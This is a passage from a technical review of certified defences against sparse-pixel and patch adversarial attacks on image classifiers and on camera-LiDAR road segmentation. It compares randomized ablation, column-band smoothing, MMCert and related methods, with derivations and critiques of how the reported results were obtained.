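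The resulting 95 per cent confidence refers to the random choice of kept pixels, not to the share of attacks that fail. For any one image, the chance that this choice produces an unwarranted certificate is at most 5 per cent. A car processing ten frames a second could issue one such certificate every two seconds on average, so it would need a higher confidence level. This requires more votes but doesn't necessarily make the guarantees smaller. With 100,000 votes and 99.9 per cent confidence, the median guarantees on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

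The certificate applies to the result of counting all possible votes, but in use the software counts only a new random sample of votes on the attacked image, and that sample can favor the wrong class. The software therefore abstains when the vote counts for the leading classes are too close to separate. Computing time is the bigger obstacle for a car, since 10,000 votes per frame at ten frames a second requires running the network 100,000 times a second.

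### Better use of the same votes

The majority rule treats all votes against the winner as if they were for one rival. Suppose the winner has 80 per cent of the votes on an MNIST image and no other class has more than 3 per cent. The majority rule can't certify the prediction against changes to eight pixels, because the winner would need about 88 per cent. However, the attacker can lower the winner's share by at most Δ (about 38 points) and raise any rival's by at most Δ, so the lead can shrink by at most 75.6 points. The lead is at least 77 points, so the winner stays ahead.

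This rule requires a lower limit for the winner and an upper limit for every rival, all of which must hold at once. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) divides the permitted chance of error equally among the classes. With an error chance of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 ImageNet classes, each limit may have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Even so, with 100,000 votes, the certified accuracy for five changed pixels rose from 61.0 to 63.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6 to 60.8 per cent on ImageNet.

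Jia and colleagues also tightened the formula. The true share of votes must be a whole number divided by C(n, k), so they round the lower limit up and the upper limits down to the nearest possible values. With so many possible votes, the rounding makes a negligible difference, and the improvement above comes from the better limits. More importantly, they proved that the bound can't be improved for the top class. For any larger number of changed pixels, there is a network with the same vote limits whose winning class loses or ties. A larger certificate therefore requires better estimates of the vote shares, some knowledge of the network or a different way of voting.

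Randomized ablation can also certify that the right class stays among the k classes with the most votes. For the top three, certified accuracy is 78.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 69.2 per cent on ImageNet when an attacker can change five pixels. This guarantee is more useful for a search engine that shows several results than for a car that has to decide whether the lane is free.

### One network for each group of pixels

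Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) changed how the voting works in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*. They divide the pixels into fixed, non-overlapping groups and train a separate network on each group, so a changed pixel can affect only one vote. Each changed pixel can therefore reduce the winner's lead by at most two. If the winner leads by 26 votes and ties go in its favour, an attacker must change at least 14 pixels.

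On CIFAR-10 they used 115 networks, so each network received about nine pixels, spaced regularly across the image. To use the votes for losing classes, they added a run-off in which every network chooses between the two leading classes. The table shows their comparison.

| Method | Median certificate, CIFAR-10 | Median certificate, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levine and Feizi | 7 | 8 |
| Jia and colleagues | 10 | 10 |
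| Hammoudeh and Lowd, without run-off | 11 | 9 |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, with run-off | 13 | 12 |

Jia and colleagues' method gained more here than in their own tests, probably because Hammoudeh and Lowd kept as few as 15 pixels per vote on CIFAR-10. With so few pixels, the network makes many errors, but these are spread over several classes, and the majority rule doesn't use that information.

On CIFAR-10, the separate networks certify a median of 13 pixels, but their accuracy without attack is 62.4 per cent, far below the 93 per cent of an ordinary network. When they only match randomized ablation's median of 10 pixels, their accuracy is 75.0 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for randomized ablation. Their certificates hold with certainty because the software counts every vote, and they take 7 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation. They also cover an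 attacker who changes the same pixels in all the training images.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, do not use voting. Their classifier covers the training data with boxes, each giving an allowed range for every pixel, and assigns an image to the class of the nearest box. The distance to a box is the number of pixels outside its ranges. Changing one pixel changes this distance by at most one, which leads directly to a certificate. They report better certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing.

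### Proofs for ordinary networks

Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and try to prove that changing any r pixels cannot alter its prediction. The method bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the pixels, whose worst case is easy to find, as it was for the linear score at the start.

These linear functions often give bounds that are too loose to certify an image when the changed pixels can be anywhere in it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, tested the linear bound on images that an exact check had shown to be safe against any single changed pixel. The bound alone proved 36 of 95 images safe for one MNIST network, and none of 61 for a CIFAR-10 network. It works better when the changes must lie within a small group of pixels, so an exact verifier can split the problem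 into many such groups and use the bound on each. This made one such verifier about three times as fast on its hardest tests.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem more flexibly. It can, for example, treat all attacks with at least two changed pixels in a certain group as one case, and it divides that case further only if the bound fails. The authors tested eleven small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with five changed pixels, for which a single digit allows about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of positions. FocusBranch verified 641 of the 740 images for which no successful attack was known, while Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tool verified 375. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch's share fell from 87 to 57 per cent.

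That is 64 per cent of all the test images for the nine MNIST networks at five pixels and 38 per cent at six. The median certificate is therefore 5 pixels, below the 8 to 12 that voting achieves. The gap is partly due to the networks themselves. At six pixels, the network was wrong or a successful attack was already known for 38 per cent of the images, and no verifier can certify those. The voting methods do better because they build a more robust classifier instead of checking an existing one.

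Exact verification is also still far from working on road images. Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten CIFAR-10 images and for only three changed pixels. They excluded images that were misclassified or had known attacks, and verified four of the remaining five. A KITTI image has 455 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

### Why a patch defeats scattered pixels

Randomized ablation can certify a prediction against a 5 × 5 patch only if it can certify it against changes to any 25 pixels. If each vote keeps 50 scattered pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 72 per cent of the votes include at least one of the 25 changed pixels, so no certificate is possible.

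Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, keep connected pixels instead. Each vote uses either one square block or one band, such as a group of neighbouring columns. In an image of w columns and h rows, a patch of m × m pixels overlaps

$$(m+s-1)^2 \text{ of the } hw \text{ blocks} \qquad \text{or} \qquad m+s-1 \text{ of the } w \text{ column bands},$$

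where s is the side of the block or the width of the band. Both wrap around at the edge of the image.

Column bands gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, a band four columns wide contains 128 pixels. A 5 × 5 patch overlaps 8 of the 32 possible bands, or 25 per cent. If each vote kept 128 scattered pixels instead, the same patch would affect 97 per cent of the votes.

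Because there are only 32 votes, the software can count them all, so the guarantee holds with certainty. The winner is safe if it leads every rival by at least 16 votes, or 17 if a tie would go to the rival. Counting every vote also lets the network abstain when a band contains no useful information. On MNIST, where many bands are entirely black, a version that allows abstention raised certified accuracy from 22 to 53 per cent on the images used for tuning.

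The table compares the two methods on the final test images with 25 changed pixels. Each entry gives certified accuracy, with accuracy without attack in brackets.

| Dataset | Scattered pixels, any 25 changes | Column bands, 5 × 5 patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 7.6% (32.4%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% (68.3%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |

The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat understates what is possible with scattered pixels, because Levine and Feizi didn't try keeping fewer than 25. With a better choice of k, Hammoudeh and Lowd obtained 28.2 per cent from the original method, 36.4 per cent with the limits of Jia and colleagues, and 41.0 per cent with their own separate networks. Column bands still do clearly better, but their lead over the best methods for scattered changes is 17 to 21 points rather than 44.

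The advantage depends on the patch's shape. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested all rectangles of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, and the certified accuracy of band smoothing ranged from 0 to 72.7 per cent. A patch one pixel wide and 24 tall overlaps only 4 of the 32 column bands of width four, but the same patch turned on its side overlaps 27, enough to change the majority vote. Changing just five pixels in well-separated columns affects 20 of the 32 votes, so column bands guarantee nothing against this attack, although randomized ablation can often certify predictions against it.

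Larger patches on larger images are harder to defend against. For a 42 × 42 patch, which covers 3.5 per cent of an ImageNet image, column bands achieved a certified accuracy of 13.9 per cent. Newer defences often hide one region at a time and keep the rest, so the network receives much more of the image. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5 per cent robust accuracy against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, and 84.5 per cent accuracy without attack. The best earlier transformer-based defence had reached 64.9 per cent robust accuracy. *MRCert* (2026), another masking defence, still includes a smoothing method among its state-of-the-art comparisons.

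Column bands also suit the shape of a laser attack on LiDAR. The attack on a car moving at 60 km/h covered a sector equivalent to about 127 of the 1,242 columns of a KITTI depth image. After gap filling, that sector could contain more than 47,000 pixels, far more than any of the pixel-count certificates above cover. If each vote used a band of 100 columns, the sector would overlap only 226 of the 1,242 bands, or 18 per cent. A guarantee would then be possible for a classifier that gives the whole scene one label, but road segmentation needs a label for every pixel, and a distant band may contain little information about the road at a particular spot.

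## A guarantee with separate budgets for colour and depth

Wang and colleagues' defence, MMCert, extends the voting of randomized ablation to two images. Its guarantee has separate limits for changed colour and depth pixels. With the settings used on KITTI Road, the guarantee can cover at most a few dozen colour pixels or a few hundred depth pixels, however good the network is.

### Sampling the two images independently

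To label a road scene, the software follows these steps:

1. Choose k₁ = 9,000 of the 465,750 colour pixels at random and hide the rest.
2. Choose k₂ = 1,000 of the 465,750 depth pixels at random, independently of the colour pixels, and hide the rest.
3. Run SNE-RoadSeg on what remains. Its output gives every pixel of the colour image one vote, "free road" or "not free road".
4. Repeat this 100 times and give each pixel the label with the most votes.

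Each vote uses 1.9 per cent of the colour pixels and 0.2 per cent of the depth pixels. A network trained on complete images does badly with so few pixels, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs on images that kept between 0 and 5 per cent of their pixels. If they chose the percentage uniformly at random, only about 4 per cent of the training examples had as few depth pixels as a vote uses.

### Deriving the guarantee

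Because the software samples the two images independently, the chance that a vote contains none of the changed pixels is a product:

$$q = \frac{\binom{n-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n}{k_1}} \cdot \frac{\binom{n-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n}{k_2}}, \qquad n = 465{,}750.$$

In the earlier example, the attacker changes 10 colour pixels and 40 depth pixels. About 82.3 per cent of votes avoid all the changed colour pixels and 91.8 per cent avoid all the changed depth pixels, so q is 75.5 per cent. The attacker can influence the other 24.5 per cent.

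Let p_A be a lower limit on the winning label's share of all possible votes, and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's share. For modified pixels, the theorem follows the single-image rule of Jia and colleagues and guarantees the label if

$$p_A - p_B \geq 2(1-q).$$

The full version also rounds the shares as they did, again with no practical effect.

The proof sorts all possible sub-samples of the clean and attacked images into three groups:

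| Sub-sample contains | Chance, clean images | Chance, attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An original pixel that the attacker replaced | 1 − q | 0 |
| Only unchanged pixels | q | q |
| A false pixel | 0 | 1 − q |

Wang and colleagues then use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, to find the worst network that is consistent with the votes on the clean images. The winner loses the most votes if as many of them as possible came from sub-samples that the attack eliminates, so its share can fall to p_A − (1 − q), but no lower. The runner-up gains the most if the network chooses it for every sub-sample with a false pixel, so its share can rise to p_B + (1 − q). The theorem requires the winner's reduced share to be at least as large as the runner-up's increased share.

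With budgets of (10, 40), the winning label needs a lead of 49 percentage points to be guaranteed. A pixel with 80 per cent of all possible votes for "road" is guaranteed to keep that label, because "road" still leads by 55.5 to 44.5 per cent in the worst case. With 70 per cent of the votes, "road" could fall behind by 45.5 to 54.5 per cent, so there is no guarantee.

The lemma also covers attackers who add or delete elements, which changes the number of elements to sample from. Wang and colleagues tested this on RAVDESS, a dataset of actors speaking with different emotions. Each clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, of which a vote keeps 5 and 1,000. For an attacker who can affect ten frames of each kind, the theorem implies the required leads in this table:

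| Attack | Lead the winner needs | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modify 10 image and 10 audio frames | 93 points | 0% |
| Add 10 of each | 78 points | over 40% |
| Delete 10 of each | 46 points | over 60% |

Even 100 unanimous votes are too few to prove a lead of 93 points at the confidence level Wang and colleagues chose, so a perfect network would also get the zero shown in the table.

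### Certifying 465,750 labels at once

Each pixel's label needs its own certificate. If every certificate had a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, a single image could contain more than 400 wrong certificates. Wang and colleagues instead set α = 0.001 for the whole image, so the chance that even one certificate is wrong is at most 0.1 per cent.

The simplest way to achieve this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally among the pixels. Each pixel may then have an error chance of only two in a billion. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, used a less wasteful rule, the Holm-Bonferroni method. They also let the software leave unclear pixels uncertified, so that one ambiguous pixel at the edge of the road doesn't spoil the guarantee for the whole image. MMCert adopts both ideas:

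1. For each pixel, find α*, the smallest error chance at which its votes satisfy the theorem.
2. Sort the pixels from the smallest α* to the largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 0.001/465,750, the next with 0.001/465,749, and so on up to 0.001/1.
4. Stop at the first pixel that fails. Certify the pixels before it and leave the others uncertified.

The limit becomes less strict as more pixels pass. The table applies this to the budgets (10, 40), using standard confidence limits.

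| Votes for the winner, out of 100 | α* | Share of pixels that must pass earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | none |
| 97 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 9% |
| 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 89% |
| 95 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 98% |

The Bonferroni correction would require 98 votes for every pixel, whereas the Holm-Bonferroni method can accept pixels with 95 votes in a clear scene. The Holm-Bonferroni method remains valid however strongly the pixels' votes depend on one another, which is essential because the same 100 network runs supply the votes for every pixel.

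With too few votes, even a unanimous pixel fails the first comparison, and the software certifies nothing. Fischer and colleagues observed a sudden drop of this kind on Cityscapes, where they certified labels against small changes to all the pixel values. With 300 votes per image, the score declined slowly as they raised the share of votes a label needed, then dropped abruptly beyond 92 per cent. This is consistent with the limit on what 300 votes can prove, which is a share of at most 93 per cent when the votes are unanimous and the image has two million pixels.

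### Scores on KITTI Road

Wang and colleagues report certified pixel accuracy, certified IoU and the certified F-score, each averaged over the 58 test scenes. The F-score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so it gives correctly labelled road pixels twice the weight they have in IoU. All three scores count every uncertified pixel as an error, even if its label is right, so each is a lower limit on the corresponding score under any attack within the budgets.

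The small image from the start shows how strict this is. The network correctly labelled 8 of its 100 pixels as road and 88 as background, for an IoU of 0.67. If the software can certify 7 of those 8 and 83 of those 88, certified pixel accuracy is 90 per cent, but certified IoU is only 7/17, or 0.41, and the certified F-score is 0.58.

Certified pixel accuracy can be high even for a network that ignores its input. No attack can change the output of a network that labels every pixel "not road". If road fills a third of the image, that network's certified pixel accuracy is 67 per cent, although its certified IoU is zero. A network could also score well by learning that the road usually lies in the lower middle of a KITTI image. Wang and colleagues don't compare MMCert with a network that receives no pixels, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on the scene.

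Wang and colleagues present the road results as curves and give no individual values in the text. The curves cover r₁ from 0 to 25, with r₂ at one to four times r₁. MMCert scored higher than randomized ablation on all three measures for every combination of budgets. Randomized ablation drew 10,000 pixels from one combined list of colour and depth pixels. Wang and colleagues chose this number so that both methods had similar accuracy without an attack.

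### The most pixels the theorem can cover

The following limits are calculations from the theorem and do not appear in the MMCert paper. In the best case, all possible votes agree and the software has counted them all, so p_A is 1 and p_B is 0. The guarantee then holds as long as q is at least one half. With 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels per vote, that allows at most

- 35 changed colour pixels, if the depth image is intact;
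- 322 changed depth pixels, if the colour image is intact;
- 31 changed pixels in each image.

The limits for one sensor at a time can't simply be combined, because an attacker who changed 35 colour pixels and 322 depth pixels could influence 75 per cent of the votes.

Using only 100 votes lowers these limits, because a small sample can't prove that the label would win every possible vote. With a total error chance of 0.001 divided among 465,750 pixels and two labels, 100 unanimous votes prove only that the winning label would get at least 81 per cent of all possible votes. The equal-budget limit therefore falls from 31 to 17. The table gives the largest r₁ for each ratio of the budgets.

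| Depth budget | MMCert, all votes | Randomized ablation, all votes | MMCert, 100 votes | Randomized ablation, 100 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r₂ = r₁ | 31 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| r₂ = 2r₁ | 29 | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| r₂ = 3r₁ | 26 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| r₂ = 4r₁ | 24 | 12 | 13 | 6 |

With 100 votes, MMCert can cover the budgets (10, 40) in a clear scene, but randomized ablation can't certify any pixels against them. Using 1,000 votes would raise MMCert's equal-budget limit from 17 to 30, but would take ten times as much computation.

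The figures' axes are compatible with these limits, but the limit of 17 assumes standard Clopper-Pearson bounds, which are exact confidence limits for a share estimated from a sample. For the runner-up, Wang and colleagues print an upper bound that equals the standard bound for one vote fewer, or zero when the runner-up has no votes. This bound is too low, because a label that wins 1 per cent of all possible votes can easily get none in a sample of 100. The printed formula would raise the equal-budget limit to 24, just inside the axis limit of 25. Any score above zero at budgets from 18 to 24 in that comparison would lack the stated level of confidence.

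### Why the advantage depends on unequal budgets

A rough version of the limit explains the pattern in the table:

$$k_1 r_1 + k_2 r_2 \leq 0.69\,n \approx 320{,}000.$$

Under MMCert, each changed colour pixel uses up 9,000 of this total and each changed depth pixel uses up 1,000. Randomized ablation keeps about 5,000 pixels from each image, so every changed pixel uses up about 5,000. One change in each image therefore uses up about 10,000 under either method, so the two methods give nearly the same results when the colour and depth budgets are equal. One colour change and four depth changes use up 13,000 under MMCert but about 25,000 under randomized ablation.

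Wang and colleagues also argue that MMCert scores better because randomized ablation keeps a varying number of pixels from each image, which makes training and prediction less stable. This can't matter much on KITTI Road, where the number of colour pixels kept typically varies by only about 50 around 5,000. The argument is more convincing for the video clips, where randomized ablation keeps about four image frames on average and 1.6 per cent of its votes are based on no image frames.

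When an attacker may modify 8 image frames and 8 audio frames of a video clip, MMCert certifies more than 40 per cent of the test clips and randomized ablation certifies none. Randomized ablation fails here because, again, too few votes were used. Certifying a clip would require proof that the winner has 96 per cent of all possible votes, but 100 unanimous votes prove only 93 per cent. With 1,000 votes, randomized ablation could have certified some clips, so the comparison makes it look weaker than it is.

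### Guessing which sensor is more exposed

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to divide 10,000 kept pixels between the images. The table shows the theorem's limit on r₁ for each division when the software counts all possible votes.

| Depth budget | k₁ = k₂ = 5,000 | k₁ = 7,500, k₂ = 2,500 | k₁ = 9,000, k₂ = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r₂ = r₁ | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| r₂ = 2r₁ | 21 | 25 | 29 |
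| r₂ = 3r₁ | 16 | 21 | 26 |
| r₂ = 4r₁ | 12 | 18 | 24 |

Their experiments followed the same pattern. The three divisions performed similarly at equal budgets, and keeping more colour pixels helped more as the depth budget grew. They therefore recommend keeping fewer pixels from the sensor that is easier to attack, as long as accuracy without an attack doesn't fall.

That advice requires the defender to know which sensor is easier to attack. If the attacker can change four times as many colour pixels as depth pixels, the division that worked best above covers only 32 colour and 8 depth pixels. Randomized ablation, which doesn't require this knowledge, covers 48 and 12. For attackers who favour the camera, Wang and colleagues switched to 4,000 colour and 6,000 depth pixels, which covers 56 and 14. But the defender doesn't know in advance whether the car will meet a sticker or a laser. Running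 both versions of MMCert wouldn't solve the problem, because the car would need a way to choose between them when their labels differ.

Training against attacks involves a similar choice. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes work in which training a model against attacks on one input made it less robust to attacks on another.

### How much depth data each vote really uses

The limit of 322 depth pixels is high only because the votes use so few depth pixels. If the network kept 10,000 colour pixels and ignored the depth image, the theorem would allow 31 changed colour pixels and any number of changed depth pixels, whereas MMCert allows 31 of each. On the theorem's limits alone, a camera-only version is never worse than MMCert at equal budgets, so the depth image is useful only if it makes the votes more accurate.

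Depth data may not contribute much at this density, because SNE-RoadSeg needs neighbouring depth pixels to calculate surface directions. When a vote keeps one depth pixel in 466, the chance that a pixel's left, right, upper and lower neighbours are all present is about one in 47 billion. The MMCert paper doesn't explain how the calculation handles hidden neighbours. Calculating the directions before hiding pixels would avoid the problem, but one changed depth pixel could then corrupt nine directions, and the guarantee would no longer be stated in terms of depth pixels.

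Wang and colleagues report no road scores for a network without depth data. Comparing their results with such a network would be easy and would show whether a certificate for two sensors is better than one for the camera alone.

Computing time remains an obstacle even with 100 votes per frame, because a car has only a tenth of a second per frame and would need 1,000 network runs a second. Fischer and colleagues needed 70 to 93 seconds to certify one Cityscapes image with 100 votes on a single graphics card, compared with about half a second for an ordinary prediction. A KITTI image has less than a quarter as many pixels, so a similar program might take 15 to 20 seconds. That time could be reduced, since the votes can run in parallel and Fischer and colleagues spent about 30 seconds of their total calculating error chances with unoptimised code.

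### Inputs whose meaning depends on both parts

Keeping a small random sample works only if the sample still contains enough evidence. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, using about 100 memes that combine a harmless image with harmless text to make a hateful message. The safety classifier LLaVA-Guard had correctly flagged all of these memes as unsafe. As in MMCert, the researchers kept random parts of the text and the image, then measured how often the classifier still answered "unsafe".

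| Share of text and image kept | Average share of "unsafe" votes | Memes certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | – |
| 50% | 12% | 0 |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 0 |

Keeping the whole image and a fifth of the text also certified nothing, as did keeping the whole text and a fifth of the image. Delattre and colleagues explain that the message often depends on one particular word and one particular part of the picture. A vote that keeps a fifth of the text and a fifth of the image includes both only 4 per cent of the time.

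Two details make the comparison less fair than it seems. Delattre and colleagues don't mention retraining the classifier on partly hidden inputs, although Wang and colleagues had found this necessary. The certification threshold is also unclear. For their own method, Delattre and colleagues call an input unsafe when more than 0.0046 per cent of the votes are "unsafe". Average shares of 1.8 to 12 per cent are far above that, so the zeros in the table must come from a stricter threshold, probably a majority.

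Their conclusion still holds under the more generous threshold, at least for the average meme. When each vote is based on half of the input, one changed word can influence half of the votes, but only 12 per cent of them are "unsafe". When each vote is based on 5 per cent of the input, one change can influence 5 per cent of the votes, but only 1.8 per cent are "unsafe". In every row, an attacker who changes a single element could, in the worst case, remove all the "unsafe" votes.

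### Whether road scenes are different

Delattre and colleagues say that MMCert suits inputs with redundant evidence, and a road surface is a good example. If free road fills a third of a KITTI image, each vote uses about 3,000 colour pixels of road, and losing any one of them hardly matters. Road segmentation with two labels is therefore close to the best case for this defence.

Each vote contains far fewer pixels from a small object than from a large one. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide covers about 310 pixels at a distance of 40 metres. An average vote contains six of the pedestrian's colour pixels, and about half of the votes contain none of the depth pixels. A 20-centimetre box on the road at the same distance covers about 12 pixels, and nearly four votes in five contain no colour pixel from it. Even without an attack, if the network labels the surrounding area as road,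 the majority will label the box as road too. Such a mistake barely affects the certified scores, because 12 pixels are a tiny share of the image.

A camera and a LiDAR both provide evidence of a parked car, but some scenes require comparing their data. A picture of an empty road on the back of a lorry looks like road in the camera image, and only the depth data show an upright surface. Zhou and colleagues recommend that fusion systems check whether their sensors agree and rely less on one that appears unreliable. MMCert's votes are poorly suited to detailed checks of this kind, since only about 19 of the 465,750 positions in an average vote have both a colour and a depth value. A large lorry might still be recognisable from separate colour and depth pixels, but a small object probably wouldn't be.

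Road scenes therefore differ from the memes in most places, but not always where a mistake is most dangerous. A fair test would use MMCert to detect pedestrians and obstacles at various distances, with and without depth data.

### Later certificates for combined inputs

No later certificate seems to set separate pixel budgets for a colour image and a depth image. COMMIT, by Huang and colleagues, covers cameras and LiDAR, but it limits how an object moves rather than how many pixels change. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that certification applies most naturally to individual parts of a system, such as its image encoder, and that certifying a fused system end to end remains difficult.

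Delattre and colleagues developed a certificate for inputs that combine text with an image. The attacker may change a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text and every pixel of the image, as long as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes stays below a limit. The method replaces some tokens at random and adds random noise to the image. This preserves more of the connection between text and image in each vote than hiding most of the input would.

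The proof applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to both inputs together. Each possible noisy copy has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the attacked input divided by its probability under the clean one. This ratio is the product of one ratio for the text and one for the image. The worst classifier answers "unsafe" on the copies with the lowest combined ratio, until its share of "unsafe" answers matches the measured share. Separate thresholds for text and image would describe the wrong set of copies, so combining two separate certificates doesn't give a joint one.

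Against an attacker who adds tokens to the end of the text, the joint certificate covered 3.07 tokens on average, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate. With one added token, it covered an image change of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. It did much worse when the attacker could replace any token, covering 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for the text-only certificate. With 10,000 votes, the full calculation took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor.

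The method could in principle cover an attacker who changes a few colour pixels arbitrarily and shifts many depth values slightly. Delattre and colleagues mention sensor fusion as a possible use but didn't test it. Their low threshold would also be hard to use in a car. Suppose the car treated a spot as blocked whenever more than 0.0046 per cent of votes were for an obstacle. An attacker would find it very hard to hide a real obstacle, but one wrong vote in 20,000 would make the car brake on an empty road.
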